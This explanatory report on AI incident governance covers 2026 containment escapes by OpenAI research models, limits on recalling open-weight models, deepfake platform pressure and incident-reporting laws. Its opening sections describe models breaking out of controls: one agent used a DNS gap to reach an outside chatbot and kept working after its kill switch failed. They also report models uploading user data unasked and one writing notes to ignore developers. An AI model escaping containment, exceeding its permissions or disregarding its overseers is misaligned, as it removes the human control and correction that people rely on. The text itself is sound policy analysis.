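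In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, unreleased OpenAI research models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites this breach and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk on the company's own scale. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported later in August that the largest planned training run was still on hold.

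A second escape followed on 20 September. An AI agent in a closed training environment found a gap in the handling of DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI's target in August had been to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. But the agent did not stop working until about two and a half hours after the review began. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

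OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes controls the company has added. According to a 2026 report in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, a new central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that produce the output, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into a program. If Control Room breaks down, the most advanced research models stop.

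The 35 seconds start when the order is given, not when the model escapes. In September the alert and the start of the review took up to 18 minutes, and someone then had to decide what to do. A faster switch saves only the time lost when the earlier one failed. OpenAI has removed the human decision in the clearest case, and work now stops automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Accepting false alarms is sensible here, since researchers can restart an interrupted training job. Automatically switching off a model that millions of customers use would be much more disruptive.

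### Who checks the developer

OpenAI judges how dangerous its own models are and earns money by releasing them. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Each pause delays products that competitors may release first. The two pauses of 2026 show that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay. Outsiders don't know how often it considered pausing but carried on, so they cannot estimate how often it misses a danger.

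Outsiders can check some incidents much better than others. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could see GPT-4o's flattery. The July breach damaged another company, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on it. For the September escape, the 35-second figure and the times for detection, review and shutdown all come from OpenAI.

Some incidents stayed private for months. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In two, models had uploaded data or an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user. One unreleased model had written notes telling itself to ignore messages from developers.

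OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected case. It promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which will usually involve third parties, take longer, even though somebody outside the company may need a warning. Fried and Sabin quote Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, as saying that the industry has no common disclosure standard and that the company is acting voluntarily. OpenAI could therefore change the deadlines at any time.

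### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A developer can respond in these ways only while the model runs on computers it controls. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on their own machine, where the developer cannot switch it off, add a filter or find out who is using it. The developer can delete its download page, withdraw the licence or publish a safer version, but existing copies will keep working. Users can also train a copy further to remove its safeguards.

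In August 2024, Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. Other users soon uploaded copies there again. Software makers cannot force customers to install a patch either, but most customers want one because the flaw endangers them. Someone who uses an image generator to make fake nude images of classmates has no reason to install a safer version.

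*Deployment corrections* (2023) sets out contingency plans for when a developer's precautions before release prove inadequate. The most obvious corrections, such as closing a user's account or withdrawing a feature, require control over access. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's files, so its last reliable chance to prevent a harm is before release. Testing before release is therefore more important for open-weight models than for models on a company's servers.

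The same property protects people from mistaken shutdowns. The US government's June 2026 order cut off all users from two Anthropic models, but no such order could have disabled copies on people's own computers. Outside researchers can also examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission, which they cannot do with OpenAI's internal models. Whether openness is worth losing a central point of control depends on how much damage the most dangerous users could do with the model.

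### After MrDeepfakes closed

Sexual deepfakes can't be stopped at any single point, because people make them with many tools and post them on many sites. The forum MrDeepfakes shut down on 5 May 2025 after a service provider cut it off, and activity on other deepfake forums rose. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University document this in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, which followed the message board 4chan and two sites that the researchers left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors.

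They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the closure and the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, they built a synthetic control, a mix of a site's other pornographic sections weighted to match the deepfake section's activity before the two events. They then repeated the calculation for the other sections, which the events should not have affected. A rank of 1 in the table means the deepfake section departed from its control more sharply than any of the others did from theirs.

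| Section | Extra posts per week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests for sexual images | 3,294 | 1 of 10 |
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 | 1 of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 | 1 of 51 |
| Site B, fakes | 17 | 23 of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 |

In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86 percent asked for a sexual fake. Most of the people to be depicted seemed to be private individuals, such as colleagues, classmates and girlfriends.

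Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved activity between sites instead of suppressing it, and that activity also grew overall. Their figures suggest that the increase came much more from new activity than from movement between sites. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts from about seven years, an average of 134 a week. Even if all its contributors had moved, they would account for little of an increase of more than 4,000 posts a week, although posts on different sites are not strictly comparable. The rise on Site A also began in mid-March, weeks before the closure, and 4chan was offline for part of April. The closure evidently did not reduce total activity, but it probably did not cause most of the increase either.

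### Hosts, payment firms and app stores

When no developer can stop a harm, a company that the people causing it depend on may be able to make it harder to cause. MrDeepfakes had run for seven years when a provider brought it down by cutting it off. Companies that rent out servers or register web addresses can do this to any site that cannot easily replace them. Site A probably can replace them, because it runs several copies of itself, uses more than one address registrar and keeps changing its DNS providers.

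Payment firms can hurt businesses that sell fakes or charge for the tools to make them. Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, tightened its rules in April 2025 as the TAKE IT DOWN Act approached. The next month its payment processor withdrew, so it could no longer take card payments and turned to cryptocurrency. Financial pressure has much less effect on 4chan, where users make fakes for strangers for free.

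App stores control what most people can easily install on a phone. In April 2024 Apple removed three apps after 404 Media reported that they advertised that they could make nude images of people without their consent. Removing an app does not affect tools that run on websites or people's own computers, but it does keep the app from people who would not go looking for such a tool. That could matter in schools, where the person making a fake image may be a pupil with a phone and no technical skill.

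Each of these companies controls far more than the harmful material, so its mistakes can affect a lot of lawful material. In July 2025 the online games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including lawful ones, after payment firms objected to some of its content. A host that disconnects a forum removes every lawful post on it. These firms also act on complaints and press reports, usually without a hearing, and their customers may have no independent body to appeal to. Cutting off a service that exists to undress people in photographs carries little of this risk. Before cutting off a site with mixed content, a host or payment firm could name the material at issue and give the site a few days to remove it.

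## Incident reports and escalation to a central authority

In most cases so far, authorities learned of a harm from the press, outside researchers or a company that chose to disclose it. An incident-reporting scheme requires companies to report serious problems to a central authority, though companies still look for problems and take the first steps against them. The authority compares the reports, and a case that passes a threshold is escalated, meaning that the authority steps in, for example by ordering every developer to fix the same weakness.

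The scheme needs separate thresholds for reporting and for central action. The authority will miss cases if the reporting threshold is too high. If the threshold for action is too low, it will end up running every response itself, more slowly than the companies closest to the problem could.

### One incident from first notice to binding order

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) uses a hypothetical attack to show how a proposed US scheme would work. Before releasing a model, its developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not threaten national security. One claim in the case is that nobody can get past the model's safeguards to use it for a cyberattack. After the release, the company discovers that someone has used the model to prepare deceptive emails to electricity grid employees,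 presumably to bring the grid down. This weakens the claim, so the company must report the incident.

Six hours after the discovery, the company calls the agency's emergency line. It describes the attack, reports that it has blocked the attacker's access, and shares what it knows about them. The agency warns the grid operator, checks that the attack has not yet happened, and gives the attacker's details to the police.

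Twenty days after the report, with the danger over, the agency looks for the cause. It obtains the attacker's full exchanges with the model and finds in them a new way around Llama Guard, a small AI model that screens requests and answers. It then issues an order that also binds other companies. Developers that had not considered deceptive emails must add them to their national security cases, and developers must test new models against a set of attacks the agency has built from this one.

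In the story, the attacker's method might work on any product that uses the same filter, but the agency sends other developers nothing until it finishes an investigation that starts on day 20. CERTs confidentially warn every affected maker soon after confirming a flaw, and the agency could do the same on the first day.

### The legal deadlines

No country has adopted Ortega's scheme, but the European Union and three US states have passed laws that require incident reporting. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

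California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which has four forms:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

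A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Published by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Set by each member state | None known |
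| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The EU's AI Office | None in the code, but up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the duty in the Act behind it | None known |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | None; first statistics due 1 January 2027 |
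| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | None; applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | None; takes effect in January 2027 |

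Even lawyers find the definitions hard to track. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces that figure to an earlier version of the act.

A harm that doubles every four days grows 1.7-fold in 72 hours and 13-fold in 15 days. California's deadline starts on the day the developer discovers the incident, but Illinois's starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting by waiting for certainty.

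The recipients have very different powers. Under Article 73, the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a notice, which can include withdrawing a dangerous product from the market. For an incident with a 15-day reporting deadline, the authority could act as late as 22 days after the company became aware of it, when the harm in the example would have grown 45-fold. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The section of SB 53 on reporting, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, gives the office no power to order a repair.

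From January 2027, a developer with one critical safety incident may have to notify four offices in three states, and possibly the EU's AI Office. None of the laws requiring these reports makes anyone responsible for combining them. California may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final passage, has a similar clause. One national recipient could therefore replace the state ones without a dispute over preemption, but only once a suitable federal rule exists.

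It is too early to judge how these duties work in practice. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, and the AI Act's main requirements for them do not apply yet. California has had a reporting portal for developers and the public since its law took effect in January 2026, but the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no statistics as filed. CalMatters (2025) notes that the yearly report will be anonymised, so readers will not learn which models were involved.

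### What counts as an incident

The number of recorded incidents depends on how an incident is defined. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm, while laws cover a few categories of severe incidents. The table applies four definitions to invented events. The entries are interpretations of the wording, and no authority has ruled on such cases.

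| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic system's error kills one patient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| An image generator makes a million fake nudes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights | No |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody has been hurt yet | Probably, as a near miss | Probably not | Probably not | No |
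| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Possibly | No | No | Yes, if catastrophic risk materially increases |

These four events could be counted as anywhere from one to four "AI incidents". Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, or how to count harm that one model spreads over many people. Grok's three million sexualised images could be one incident or three million, and a law that measures damage per incident would apply differently in each case.

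California's SB 53 did not apply to the first prominent case after it took effect, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law's definition, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a break-in at a software company normally causes neither. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, called the gap a mistake. It arose partly from bargaining. Amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

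### Harms that the thresholds miss

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether criteria of this kind catch the incidents they should. They drew eight criteria from ideas that recur in rules for public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear power, and applied them in a fixed order. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm was and whether it crossed borders. Theft of model weights, loss of control and help with a weapon of mass destruction lead to immediate escalation even if nobody has been hurt.

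The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents, nearly all of them documented cases. For each, they asked whether the framework would have escalated it, at what point, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed cyber-espionage with an AI coding tool; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
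| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with unconfirmed AI involvement; military targeting, which many rules exclude; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause. Gomez and colleagues compared the results with the text of the AI Act and SB 53, without applying the laws to the incidents, and found several kinds of harm that these laws tend to miss.

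Developers can see some dangers long before anyone is hurt. A company may know that thieves have its model's weights but cannot see what they do with them, while police who later investigate an attack may not know about the theft. SB 53 requires the company to report the theft only once it has led to death or injury. International health rules, by contrast, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox at once. The EU code comes closer to this approach, with a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches.

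Small harms can also add up. Each of Grok's images might rate two or three on the study's five-point severity scale, but users made thousands an hour. SB 53 has no rule for adding incidents together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to combine incidents with the same root cause.

Medium-sized harms do not fit neatly into the reporting categories. A breach that exposed 10,000 people and caused documented distress would be far below California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. The AI Act's categories are broader but harder to apply, because an engineer looking at usage data cannot easily tell whether an event infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

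Incident reporting works worst for harms without a beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress. If this always triggered escalation, the authority would be on constant alert, and if it never did, the authority would ignore a serious problem. Gomez and colleagues recommend measuring the normal level and reporting abnormal changes, as banks do for fraud. For example, a developer might have to report if the number stayed above 550,000 for two weeks. This would require developers to agree on what to measure and to measure it continuously, whereas their published figures are occasional snapshots.

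Some of these results depend heavily on the assessors' judgment. The deepfakes and the psychological harm reached only level three in every category of harm, and the framework normally requires level four. They qualified for escalation because the assessors treated each as a cluster, which other assessors might have scored lower. The sample also contains only ten incidents, most of which had already attracted attention, so it is little help in estimating how many false alarms the criteria would produce.

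Even with better thresholds, developers cannot report incidents they cannot see. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign, and the companies' data would not have revealed it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A centre that accepts reports only from developers would lose these sources.

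### The national-security proposal and its critics

Ortega's main innovation is to define an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a model's national security case. The OECD has a category for events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, but staff on duty at night may be unable to judge what is plausible. Under Ortega's proposal, the company makes much of this judgment before release. The definition includes near misses, as reporting rules in nuclear power do. In 2024 an American plant had to report that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no threat of a meltdown.

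The 24-hour deadline also follows older reporting rules. American laboratories must report an escaped organism within 24 hours, nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours depending on severity, and airlines must report accidents immediately. After receiving a report, the agency could investigate with access to the model and require changes from every relevant developer.

The definition has a loophole, which Ortega acknowledges, because a company that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But almost any misuse weakens a broad claim a little, and Ortega leaves open how much weakening should count as an incident.

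Over-reporting is a real danger. In 2018, after Britain began requiring organisations to report data breaches within 72 hours, its data protection regulator received about 500 calls a week, roughly a third of them about breaches that did not need to be reported. Too many reports may still be better than too few. Suppose that developers have 1,000 possible incidents a year, ten of them serious, and report them all. A quick check that picks out 80 percent of the serious ones and 10 percent of the others would leave 107 to investigate, including eight serious ones. A narrow duty that produced only 20 reports, three of them serious, would save most of that work but miss seven serious incidents. The broad duty is better only if the central authority has enough staff for 1,000 quick checks, since otherwise urgent reports wait in the queue.

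Liability gives companies a reason to report as little as possible, because a report may admit that a safeguard failed and a victim's lawyer could use it in court. Companies could also choose not to look for incidents, and Ortega does not settle how actively developers must monitor their users. A law could bar courts from using the reports as evidence while still letting them consider the underlying facts. This might make it harder for victims to find out what happened, so the protection should not cover companies that report late or conceal facts.

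Keeping incident reports secret helps keep attackers from learning about unrepaired weaknesses, but it can also keep the warning from people who could act on it. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. A national-security agency would probably disclose even less, and its files would be a valuable target, as Gold Eagle's are. A sensible compromise would be to give other developers the technical details immediately and in confidence, then publish a summary after a fixed period.

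The most basic objection is that a centre may receive reports it cannot act on. Ortega's agency would have legal powers, but the proposal does not cover open-weight models or explain how the government would get the engineers it needs. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, recommends giving governments emergency powers that switch on automatically under conditions defined in advance. Officials could then demand data quickly and temporarily restrict an AI system, subject to court review. Chatham House also proposes teams of experts from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already work with developers. Automatic triggers would save time spent arguing about whether an emergency exists, but officials would still need a way to act on emergencies that nobody foresaw.

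### Whether reporting shortened later responses

Aviation offers a clear example of how failing to share an incident report can lead to deaths. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

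In 1976 the US government opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect reports of near misses. NASA runs it, removes names from the reports and issues warnings, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules. Pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days usually escape a penalty. Separating collection from enforcement reduces the liability risk of reporting, but NASA's warnings are not binding. Air travel has become much safer since, but aircraft, radar and training also improved, and no study appears to isolate the effect of reporting on response times.

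New safety rules have followed disasters at very different speeds. Ortega describes how the FAA set new standards for cockpit doors about four months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. New requirements for co-pilots came more than four years after a Colgan Air crash in 2009, and fire rules for nuclear plants came five years after a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975. The authorities knew about all three events immediately, so reporting alone does not make rulemaking fast.

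Studies of breach notification measure harm rather than how quickly institutions respond. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that American state laws requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches reduced the resulting identity theft by about 6 percent. These laws mainly inform victims, who can then watch their accounts, so the result is stronger evidence for warning people at risk than for reporting to a central office.

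A central authority can also hesitate when it has the information and power to act. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive within nine days. Its staff then estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model the next day, the EU the day after, and the FAA on 13 March. Sending AI incident reports to several authorities at once would give the others a chance to act when the lead authority hesitates.
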